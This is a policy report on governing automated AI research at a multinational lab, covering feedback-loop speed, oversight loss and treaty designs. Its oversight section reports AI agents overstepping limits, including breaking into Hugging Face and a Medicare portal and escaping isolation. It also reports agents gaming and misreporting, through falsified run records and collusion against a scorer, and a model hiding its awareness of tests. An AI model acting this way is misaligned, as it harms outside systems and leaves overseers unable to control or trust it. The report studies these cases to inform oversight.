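The first meeting would probably come too early to tell these cases apart. Management would have to know whether the second doubling took 1.8 months or 2.4, and software progress is hard to measure. Epoch estimates a doubling every eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. A lab with complete records of its own experiments should do better, but probably not well enough to tell within half a year whether r is above 1. The difference would become clear in the second half-year, when software would double six more times if r = 1.2 and two more times if r = 0.8.

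The starting speed matters at least as much as r. If the first doubling takes one month instead of two, nine doublings are complete by the council's first meeting when r = 1.2, and four when r = 0.8.

Some of the model's omissions make it too slow. Real labs keep buying chips, and a lab with growing compute would move faster than the table shows. Other omissions make it too fast. People still choose most of the research today, and the handover to AI may take years. Twice as many copies may do much less than twice as much research, since they can duplicate one another's work. The model also holds r constant, although r must eventually fall as software approaches the physical limit for a given machine.

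Training time is another omission. A lab can't build a new model every three weeks if each one takes three months to train. Forethought replies that a lab could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs, or improve the tools and instructions around a model without retraining it. If training became 30 times as efficient, the lab could cut a two-month run to three weeks and train the model with ten times as much effective compute. Its report concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. That is plausible for the first few doublings, but it requires labs to keep shortening their runs, which they have had less reason to do until now.

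### Where the estimates of r come from

Researchers estimate r from history by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, for image recognition between 2012 and 2022, using the number of researchers in the field as a stand-in for effort. It also estimated r for computer chess (0.8), linear programming (1.1), the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (1.6) and programs that solve logic problems (3.5). Forethought made a cruder estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, based on the median class of algorithm improving by 28% a year on large problems while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year.

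Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures omit. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains from better fine-tuning and faster ways of running a model, which might double r. Counting gains in capability, which efficiency figures miss, might double it again. These adjustments give a range of about 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical figures come from years when researchers had more compute every year. Davidson and colleagues cite a separate calculation, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, with a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

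Davidson contributed to all of these estimates, so they are not independent. Cunningham and colleagues provide a partial check. They put both software progress and growth in research effort at three times a year, which gives r = 1. But they also list estimates of software progress ranging from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to ten times. With the same growth in research effort, r would be about 0.8 if software progress were 2.5 times a year and about 2.1 if it were ten times.

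The best estimates of r lie close to 1, the threshold above which progress accelerates and below which it slows. In the two-month example, r = 0.5 gives two doublings before the council's first meeting. With r = 2 there would be six, and growth in the model would become infinite before the end of the seventh month. With r = 3.6 that would happen before the council met at all. The data don't show which of these outcomes would occur, but they do suggest that progress in the early months of full automation would be faster than today even at the low end, because software now doubles only about once every six months.

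### What could hold the loop back

The most serious objection to a rapid speedup is a shortage of compute for experiments, since extra researchers without extra GPUs would mostly be waiting. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

Forethought answers that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same GPUs can run more experiments. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. With abundant AI labour, copies of an AI could also check each experiment for bugs beforehand and stop it as soon as the answer was clear.

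Newer evidence makes this reply weaker than it looked in 2025. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, software progress in the main phase of training has been about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale and only 1.5 times at small scale. Some improvements seem to help only in very large training runs, so a lab can't find them without a lot of compute. In an extreme version, described in the paper's appendix, capabilities stop improving once compute stops growing. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since software has still improved considerably at small scale. Nobody has yet run the direct test, which would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress.

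Another objection is that some research tasks will be hard to automate. If agents did 90% of the work instantly and people still had to do the rest, research could go at most ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related "growth spurt", in which AI speeds up the parts of model development that are easy to check, such as making a model cheaper to run, until the parts it can't improve become the limit. They expect bigger gains in the easily checked parts than in the design of new model architectures, where a test costs much more.

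Training data may work the same way. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can write its own practice problems in mathematics and coding and keep only those that check out, because checking an answer is easier than finding it. Many other skills have no such check. An explosion might therefore begin in coding and mathematics and reach the rest of the economy much later, or not at all. That would do little to reassure a council, because coding and mathematics are the skills AI research needs most.

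Defenders of the loop reply that people would concentrate on the tasks AI couldn't do, and that fewer and fewer of these would remain. AI may already be taking over judgment, the part of research most often said to resist automation. In an Anthropic comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the company's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for the Claude models of 2025. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit sums to solving famous open problems within about three years. Testing an idea in AI research can require a cluster of GPUs, though, while checking a proof does not.

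Diminishing returns, the last of the main objections, are already included in r. An estimate of 1.4 means that efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of effort, even as improvements got harder to find. A critic therefore has to show that returns will fall faster than they did before. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. The robot picks the fruit that is easy to reach, so its early results are weak evidence of how it will do with the fruit higher up.

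A METR test is consistent with the idea that improvements get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. The Decoder reports that METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from the highly optimised recipe that held the record in a public contest in March 2026. Human contributors had needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed. The models, with budgets of up to $10,000, made only small contributions. Earlier studies in which agents beat human experts at similar tasks may have started from less optimised recipes, where gains were easier to find.

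Forethought argues that the first AI able to do all AI research would only be about as good as people, and that there is no reason to think people are close to the limit. That seems right about the limit, but r could fall below 1, ending the acceleration, long before software reached it. Human population growth also accelerated and then slowed. By Davidson and colleagues' figures, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and later doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

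### What the evidence shows so far

Epoch AI's public index shows no acceleration in the past two years. Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In its data, the best score rose 14 points a year from September 2024 to the start of September 2026. A strong feedback loop should have increased that rate.

Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compared the two in spring 2026. Outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch's index, but on Anthropic's it represented about six months of progress in two. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while hard mathematics drives Epoch's at the top end. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because those are the skills that would start a feedback loop. That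 is a good reason, but Anthropic builds and scores the index itself and has a commercial interest in the results.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's report on Anthropic, which found that the company's progress sped up in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. The report relies on unpublished data and Anthropic's own index, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

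Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that the company has acknowledged its current pace could be twice that of 2024–25. Both can be true, since a lab's pace can double for a few months and then fall back. Even a lasting doubling would not show that r is above 1, because progress could have sped up once and then continued steadily at the new speed.

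Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, at a time when the company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues call the feedback loops "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration.

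The 9% is probably too high, because it rests on engineers' opinions of their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of between 1.4 and two times. With those gains, the same arithmetic gives 2% to 4% per point, and the loop would have to be roughly three and a half to seven times stronger to sustain itself. The futurist Naam reaches a similar figure of five to ten times in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Citing OpenAI's data, he argues that AI still automates only short pieces of research, and he expects each gain in capability to produce a smaller speed-up than the last. These figures make it unlikely that a self-sustaining explosion was under way in mid-2026. They are weaker evidence about 2027, because the strength of the loop depends on how much of the research AI does, and that share is rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its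 research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Two of the paper's coauthors write in a note for METR (2026) that none of the evidence for a bottleneck is overwhelming and that they "cannot rule out" an extended and rapid acceleration. Naam also says that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Expert opinion varies a lot with the question. *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (Semafor, 2026) reports that 23 of 25 AI experts in a 2025 survey said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, but experts can agree that something could happen without thinking it likely. That same year, METR asked a different group for the chance that growth in effective compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) would triple in speed by 2029. The median was 20% for experts and 8%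 for superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction.

Some forecasters have shortened their timelines since METR's report on Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi, describes new estimates from the AI Futures Project and from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Zvi puts the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns that others are overreacting to a report that largely confirmed what the companies had already said. The Random Archivist's *2027*, a personal blog and a weak source, reports that OpenAI rated a new version of Astra "High" for AI self-improvement in November 2026. If so, Astra is one level below full automation on OpenAI's scale, while the model with r assumes full automation.

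### A council that meets twice a year

Suppose a council votes in January to let the lab run 5,000 research agents on a fixed number of GPUs. If full automation follows at once and software doubles every two months, the same GPUs can run the equivalent of 40,000 agents by July, or at least 20,000 with r = 0.8. Management has bought no more GPUs and exceeded no compute limit, but the programme is no longer the one the delegates examined. The delegates' papers would also be out of date, because software could improve by most of another doubling if the lab's staff finished them six weeks before the meeting.

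Meeting more often would help less than one might expect. With r = 1.2, a council that met every quarter would see one doubling before its first meeting, then two, two and four in the following quarters. By the end of the year, each doubling would take about three weeks. Several governments can hardly agree on a position in that time, let alone check the lab's evidence first. Cunningham and colleagues list lagging institutions and less time to put safeguards in place among the main dangers of a rapid acceleration.

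The slower case gives the council more time, but its meeting schedule would still be a problem. With r = 0.8, software's doubling time would stay below its present six months for about two years. The council's first few meetings would matter most, and they would take place before anyone could tell whether the loop was going to fizzle. If the council waited for proof of acceleration, it would get that proof after the fastest months of a fizzle or in the middle of an explosion.

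All of these figures start from full automation, which no lab has reached. If a council approved automated research in 2027, it might well see an ordinary pace for the first year, while people still made most of the choices. It could then renew the approval out of habit as agents took over those choices. Zvi argues more generally that a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will come after 2027, or if it has no fallback in case they don't come in 2027. The member states would therefore need to decide at the first vote what measured pace or degree of automation would halt the programme or call them back early, because either could be reached before the next scheduled meeting.

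## What human oversight is lost when AI systems and highly autonomous agents do the work?

The speed of the feedback loop would matter less if people at the lab could follow what the agents were doing and stop them when something went wrong. Critics of automated research doubt that people could do this, even at today's pace. Agents produce more work than people can check, and a flaw in the unchecked part can end up in the next model, which then does the research for the model after that. Because the models are used internally, the council would hear of a problem only if management noticed and reported it.

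### More work than people can read

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that AI research agents could write about 10,000 times as much as human reviewers could read. It assumes 10,000 agents that each produce about 1,000 tokens a second, or roughly a trillion tokens a day in total. It compares this with 1,000 full-time reviewers who each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, or about 100 million words a day in total, and counts one token as one word. Epoch AI has found that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If the number of agents grows at the same rate, the ratio reaches about a million by 2030.

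Some of these assumptions favor a high estimate of the agents' output. The figure of 1,000 tokens a second is a milestone that the chip maker Nvidia announced for one model in 2025. Lermen also assumes that whenever one agent waits for a result, another uses its share of the machines, and that the lab has enough compute left over for everyone's experiments. If each agent instead wrote 50 tokens a second and spent half its time waiting, the 10,000 agents would still write about 250 times as much as 1,000 people could read, and few labs could assign 1,000 people to reading. At a multinational lab with 5,000 agents and 50 reviewers, the agents would write about 2,500 times as much as the reviewers could read. That ratio would double each time better software doubled the number of agents.

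Nobody reads everything a human research team writes. The head of a laboratory reads the results, asks questions and looks closely at a sample. Sampling would also catch common mistakes by agents, and many of their mistakes would be common because thousands of copies of one model share the same weaknesses. It works badly for rare, serious events. If one run in 10,000 contains a serious breach, reviewers who read 100 runs a day have about a 1% chance of coming across one on any given day.

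Labs therefore use AI systems to read and summarise the work and flag whatever looks suspicious. Lermen has several doubts about this. People tend to stop double-checking an automatic process after its first few rounds go well. Many monitors rely on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, which doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers are also working on more efficient designs whose reasoning people can't read, and a research agent assigned to make models cheaper might adopt one simply because it scored well. Finally, the monitor itself has to be trustworthy. Alignment research aims to make AI systems trustworthy, but Lermen expects it to gain less from automation than capability research does, because it has few clear scores for agents to work towards.

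Outside investigators have already had to rely on AI to read the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the July attack on Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 records of agent runs, most of them very long and often many millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at a cost of about $400,000. These AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could check only in places. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another made up differences between two datasets. The AI readers also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were examining. When one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious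 change under a harmless description, the summary didn't clearly describe this as malicious and deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the activity. The investigators caught no deliberate deception in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed it. They also say they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI help. A lab with permanent reviewers and its own tools should do better than three visitors did in six days, but it would have much more than one incident to review.

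OpenAI's evidence is more encouraging. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from investigating the incident to improve its monitors on this kind of behaviour, and it is still unclear how well they would catch something unfamiliar.

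The volume problem also affects what "human approval" can mean. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) cites a red line that a group of international scientists proposed in 2024: no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper points out that nobody has settled what would make such approval meaningful. It proposes, as a minimum, that developers understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when agents do the work. A person who approves a change without understanding it would formally comply with the red line but would not meet that minimum.

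### Flaws that pass to the next model

After a two-day workshop with 20 experts, Clymer and colleagues wrote that they expect several risks by the time a lab would suffer more from giving up its AI agents than from laying off half its engineers and researchers. Agents whose aims differ from their developers' might sabotage safety work by planting harmful content in training data, falsifying experiments or failing to report bad behaviour in the models they grade. They might also use the lab's compute for work that nobody assigned.

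A flaw can pass from one AI model to the next without any sabotage. Labs train new models partly on text and grades produced by earlier ones. Suppose a model has learned to prioritize passing a test over solving the problem behind it. As a research agent, it writes practice problems for its successor and gives full marks to answers that pass the test by a shortcut. The successor learns the shortcut, then writes and grades problems for the model after it. Test scores rise throughout, so management sees only progress. To catch the flaw, the lab would have to check the answers in some way that the agents hadn't designed.

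OpenAI has described something like the beginning of this process. When it reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model behind the July attack, it found that elaborate forms of cheating had become more frequent and that training had then reinforced them. Severe cases of agents communicating without permission had also increased. OpenAI saw these trends only after the attack, so a flaw can grow during training without staff understanding it. This is different from one model passing a flaw to another. The METR investigators had no mandate to examine whether the research model had produced training data for other models, and none of the incidents below is a documented case of a flaw passing between models. This step of the argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is much thinner than the evidence on volume.

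Tests before a vote might not reveal an inherited flaw. Lermen cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview. Probes of the model's internal activity found signs that it had detected a test in 29% of transcripts, but the model mentioned this in about 1%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal, misbehaviour increased modestly. The tests were still informative, but a delegate who reads only the scores may think the model behaves slightly better at work than it does.

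If a lab finds such a flaw, it can normally return to an older model, but only if it knows which generation picked up the flaw and has kept that generation's predecessor and training records. Lermen's worst case is a far more capable system that resists correction and prevents its own replacement, so the lab can no longer go back, retrain or pause. He presents this as an illustration, and some of its steps need abilities that today's models don't have.

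### Out of outsiders' sight

When Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the British and American government institutes that test AI models examined them only before public release and had no way to track the models companies were using internally. California's quarterly summaries have since changed that a little. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that as models improve, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also grow".

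An incident in Australia shows how long a government can go without knowing what an AI agent has done. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching public medical spending, an ordinary task that involved no hacking. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

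| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security hole | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute are told | 92 |
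| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI found the break-in only during a review of billions of past runs, and took another four weeks to report it. Australia's own systems had also missed it. OpenAI emailed its report to an inbox for tips from the public, and the news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. A founding agreement for a multinational lab would need to specify who receives such a warning as well as who must send it.

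The damage seems to have been small. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, report that the portal held aggregated figures on healthcare use and that OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the agent carried on after the site blocked it, and said that three other government health websites might have been affected.

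OpenAI and Anthropic have since told the Australian parliament that reporting such a breach is at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce a law in 2027 to make reporting mandatory and create an AI regulator. The owners of a multinational lab could require the lab to report breaches to them promptly from the start, but that might not help the country that suffers the breach. For example, an agent at a European lab could break into a portal in Australia, which would have no seat on the council.

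### Test agents and research agents

The Hugging Face attack involved many more agents than the Medicare case. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began using a shared internal service to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, although OpenAI had tried to isolate them. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later had to deal with the consequences were never told. On 4 July the agents' activity took the service down. Security staff repaired it without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July agents had set up a new message board.

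METR counted about 1,200 agents on that board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. Those on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face and gained access to many of its servers and some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and a day later the company realised that its own agents were responsible.

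The agents were trying to pass a test that required them to break into programs in a prescribed way, which didn't work for many of the programs. They soon found a shortcut to the right answers but expected the scoring system to reject it, so they looked for information on how the scoring worked, and that search led to the attack. METR estimates that collective efforts to fool the scoring made up most of the activity on the board in the two days before the attack. This is a mild form of what Clymer and colleagues feared, agents using a lab's compute for work that nobody had assigned. The efforts achieved nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check that the agents were trying to get around.

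A council can't assume that such behaviour would be as frequent in a research programme. OpenAI had given these agents hacking tasks, deliberately weakened their safeguards to see what they could do, and let the most active ones reason for an exceptionally long time. In a later experiment of the same kind, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the agents had the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers get. The agents on the board were also a small minority of those running.

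The conditions that led to the attack are easier to find in a research programme. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Research has many questions with no good answer, and a research agent usually has a score to raise. An agent that keeps looking for ways to raise its score when it should report failure is in much the same position as the agents in July. Some of those agents refused to take part in the attack, but more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in, though many noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

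Agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the run records that the investigators examined. The falsified entries they found were small and obvious tests, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people and were trying to fool an automatic scorer. That is somewhat reassuring about their intent, but a reviewer who relies on the records still has to deal with false entries.

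Another OpenAI case is closer to automated AI research. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that can work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, and it found a good one. It was told to post the result only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the benchmark's public instructions, which asked for submissions on a public website. It spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment to do this, whereas earlier models had given up.

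OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. One came from another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had picked up the method during an evaluation. The method worked, so nobody was harmed, but a harmful one could have spread the same way, and by then the lab couldn't have taken it back.

This case is also the best evidence that oversight can work. OpenAI had kept use limited and monitored it, so it saw behaviour that its tests had missed and paused access. It then built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole run, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It published this on 20 July, the same day it traced the Hugging Face attack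 to agents in a different set of evaluations, where its reasoning monitors weren't running. The safeguards seem to have helped where OpenAI's management chose to apply them.

All of this evidence comes from incidents that a company found and chose to describe. Jose and Thomas note that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed agents reaching outside systems, so the problem isn't limited to OpenAI, but nobody outside the companies knows how many cases remain undiscovered. METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions to investigate about the July attack, but OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, could redact non-public information from the report, and no longer allowed anyone to run the main model involved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR thinks a thorough investigation would need, including the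 ability to run the models, complete records, staff interviews and searches of the training data. Governments that owned the lab could give their inspectors all of this access without a company's permission.

### Other programmes that raise the same problems

A rule that covered only automated AI research would have missed both the Medicare agent and the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because none of them was developing a new model. To decide which other programmes deserve similar treatment, a council could ask whether the output improves the lab's next model, whether people can review it as fast as agents produce it, and whether its effects can leave the lab or prove irreversible. Automated research raises concerns on all three counts, though the last depends on whether the agents can reach the internet.

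| Programme | Improves the next model? | Can people keep up? | Can effects leave the lab or prove irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Yes | No, they read summaries | Yes, if agents have outside access or a result leaks |
| Long-running agent that maintains software | Only if it can change the training code | They can check its changes, but not every step | Yes, if it has outside access or broad logins |
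| Large group of cooperating agents | Depends on the task | Hardly, beyond a small group | Yes, and a group can do more than one agent |
| Model that keeps learning in use | Yes, it turns into the next model | They can test it, but not read what changed | The lab can restore an old copy, but not undo its actions |

How long an agent runs is a poor guide to how much oversight is lost. If an agent works on a mathematical proof for a month inside a closed network, mathematicians can check the proof without checking how the agent found it, nothing leaves the network, and the work doesn't improve the lab's next model. An agent that maintains the lab's software for the same month can delete data or, with the right login, alter the code that trains the next model. Staff can probably read its changes, since one agent makes a limited number, but they would need something like OpenAI's monitor of whole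 runs to see their combined effect.

Large groups of agents are harder to review because reviewers have to follow the messages between agents as well as each agent's work. METR found that the agents in July reached several goals that even a very long-lived single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. Some spoiled their own runs to get information for the others. Management had not planned the group, so a rule that counted only the groups a lab meant to create would have missed it. Counting all the agents that can reach a common service, whatever their tasks, would be safer.

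Models that keep learning while in use most closely resemble automated research. Today a lab usually trains a model, tests it and then leaves it unchanged while people use it. A model that learned from its own work would change every day, even after a council had approved it. Clymer and colleagues describe a similar process called "recursive learning", in which a model produces its own training data, learns from it, and gets better at producing more. They call the idea speculative, and none of the 2026 incidents involved it. If it worked, the lab would have a feedback loop without any research agents. Staff could repeat their tests every week, but nobody could read the changes line by line, because they would be in the billions of numbers inside the model. Restoring a saved copy would remove whatever the model had learned since, but it would not affect a stolen copy, which Clymer and colleagues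 warn could keep improving in someone else's hands.

Some of these answers depend on permissions that management can change in minutes. If management cuts the maintenance agent off from the internet and the training code, the agent needs little more attention from the council than other software does. But if a staff member later restores access to both to fix an urgent fault, the agent can again alter the next model and reach outside systems, even though its name, task and share of the compute haven't changed.

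## Which decisions have governments kept for themselves in joint projects and in plans for a joint AI lab?

If a staff member gives the maintenance agent its old access back, the council will learn of it only if the founding agreement requires someone to report such changes or ask about them. No multinational AI lab has had to settle such rules yet, but researchers have drafted plans for one, and governments have run joint projects in other fields for seventy years. Most of the plans give governments a say over which models to release, who may join and who pays. Very few mention using models as researchers.

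### The nine major decisions of "Intelsat for AGI"

Most proposals on this scale are general. The most detailed is a draft treaty by the philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. He models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. He calls the note a work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

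Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI, and would pay for much larger training runs than the companies could manage alone. A simple majority would decide most questions, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could decide them alone. "Major decisions" would also need support from other founders, so the other governments would have a real say only over decisions listed as major.

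| Major decision in the draft treaty | Would it cover automated research inside the project? |
|---|---|
| Which company develops the AI | Only if members write conditions into the contract |
| Limits on the written principles that guide the AI's behaviour | Only if the principles bar the AI from such work |
| When to deploy a model | Only if "deploy" includes internal use |
| Whether to pass intellectual property to companies | No |
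| When to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | No |
| Whether to turn away a willing member | No |
| Whether a non-member is in good standing | No, this concerns conduct outside the project |
| Changes to the treaty | Yes, members could add a rule |
| Enforcement of the project's agreements | Only if an agreement already restricts it |

MacAskill's list of major decisions is open, since he introduces it with "include", but he doesn't specify who would decide whether an unlisted decision is major. Unless someone classed it as major, the project's own use of AI systems as researchers would be an ordinary decision.

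He hasn't overlooked automated research, because the draft is strict about it everywhere else. A member that wants to train a model outside the project with more than 10^27 computing operations would need the project's approval and would have to accept checks that the model was not gaining the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". Inspectors would have trouble deciding what counts as "meaningfully". By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude already led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, so a strict inspector might refuse any model as good as the current best.

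The difference in treatment follows from MacAskill's goals for the project. He wants it to have at least a short monopoly on AGI so that it can slow down during an intelligence explosion, and he thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable. He also expects the project to later build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so automated research inside the project is probably part of the plan. But the decision to pause isn't on the list either. Under the default rule, the United States could decide alone when to start and stop the research agents, which is in tension with MacAskill's aim that no single country should end up controlling superintelligence.

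### Whether the other rules would catch it

The vote on when to deploy a model is the most obvious one that might cover automated AI research, but the draft treaty doesn't define deployment. AI companies often use "internal deployment" to mean running a model in-house. If the treaty uses the word that way, members would vote before the project's engineers used a new model for anything, even as a coding assistant, and would soon find the votes tedious. If deployment only means giving outsiders access, research agents used inside the project would never come before the board. MacAskill lists deployment alongside the release of weights and the transfer of commercial rights, which suggests the narrower meaning.

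Even under the broad reading, the members would approve a model but not how it is used. The managers could later let an approved coding assistant choose its own experiments without a vote, because they would not be deploying a new model.

The draft also requires AI development to follow a "responsible scaling policy", which the members would adopt by a supermajority. The term comes from Anthropic's safety framework. If members copied a company's framework, they would probably copy its threshold for AI self-improvement too. Members would then have voted on the threshold, but managers would judge whether a model had crossed it, perhaps on evidence as weak as the survey of 16 staff that Anthropic relied on in February 2026.

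The scaling policy is still the better of the two places to add an approval requirement. One sentence in it could require a vote before any AI system starts experiments that no person chose. The draft leaves open whether changing the policy would take the same majority as adopting it. If it did, the policy might also be harder to weaken than a company's.

A security measure could give the founders more control than either rule. If technically feasible, MacAskill would encrypt each model's weights, give every founding member a part, and allow decryption only when two-thirds of the founders agree. A lab ordinarily has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so a strict version of this measure would let the founders block any internal use. MacAskill's aim, however, is to stop the United States from seizing the project, and he proposes kill switches in the data centres for the same reason. Neither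 measure would show the founders what a model was doing, and once they had unlocked its weights for testing, staff could also use it to run research agents.

### A vote on internal use, in a project with one owner

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what should happen if the US government took direct control of AGI development, so her project has a single owner. She proposes a civilian board of technical experts that would vote on what the project does, with legal power from Congress to allow or forbid it. The board's two main powers would be approving training at each new level of compute and approving the use of a model inside the project for listed research purposes.

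The project's technical teams would have to give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific activity is safe enough in a specific setting. They would do this before training a model, after the main phase of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it more access to systems, data or compute. The board could approve internal use for one purpose and refuse it for another.

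The last of these checkpoints would cover changes that a vote on deployment misses. A manager who wanted to let the coding assistant pick its own experiments, or to put the maintenance agent back on the internet, would have to return to the board, because either change would expand a model's permissions. The board would need a threshold for review, though, so that it didn't have to approve minor changes such as logins.

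Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project's safety teams to write a plan for automated research, which the board would have to approve. The plan would set out how much authority AI systems may have, how far they may speed up the work, and which safety research they should do. She recommends a hard limit on the speed-up, partly because if automation made development 30 times as fast, people might have to spend at least 30 times as many hours on review to keep up. She proposes no figure for the limit, and a lab would struggle to measure the speed-up.

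A multinational lab couldn't simply copy this arrangement, because no government votes in it. The president could order an immediate halt to training, but the experts would decide whether to let research agents start. Hastings-Woodhouse wants them to judge technical safety and leave strategy to political bodies. She concedes that the two can't be cleanly separated, since fear of a rival can affect how much risk a board accepts. Separating them would be harder still in a lab with seven or nine owners, some of whom will fear the rival more than others.

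She also thinks that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause. Governments that adopted her checkpoints should expect a pause too, if they applied them honestly.

### Plans that leave the choice to the leadership

Other plans for joint projects give member governments less say. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per country, and votes weighted by contribution, and finds that each risks either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks it more likely that the US government would decide and notify or consult the others. Under that arrangement, an ally that objected to automating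 AI research could complain, or withdraw its money, chips or researchers.

He expects the partners to share some information internally about each large training run, such as when it will start, how long it will last, and how much compute and which data it will use. His account of decision-making doesn't separately cover research agents, which a lab can start without a new training run.

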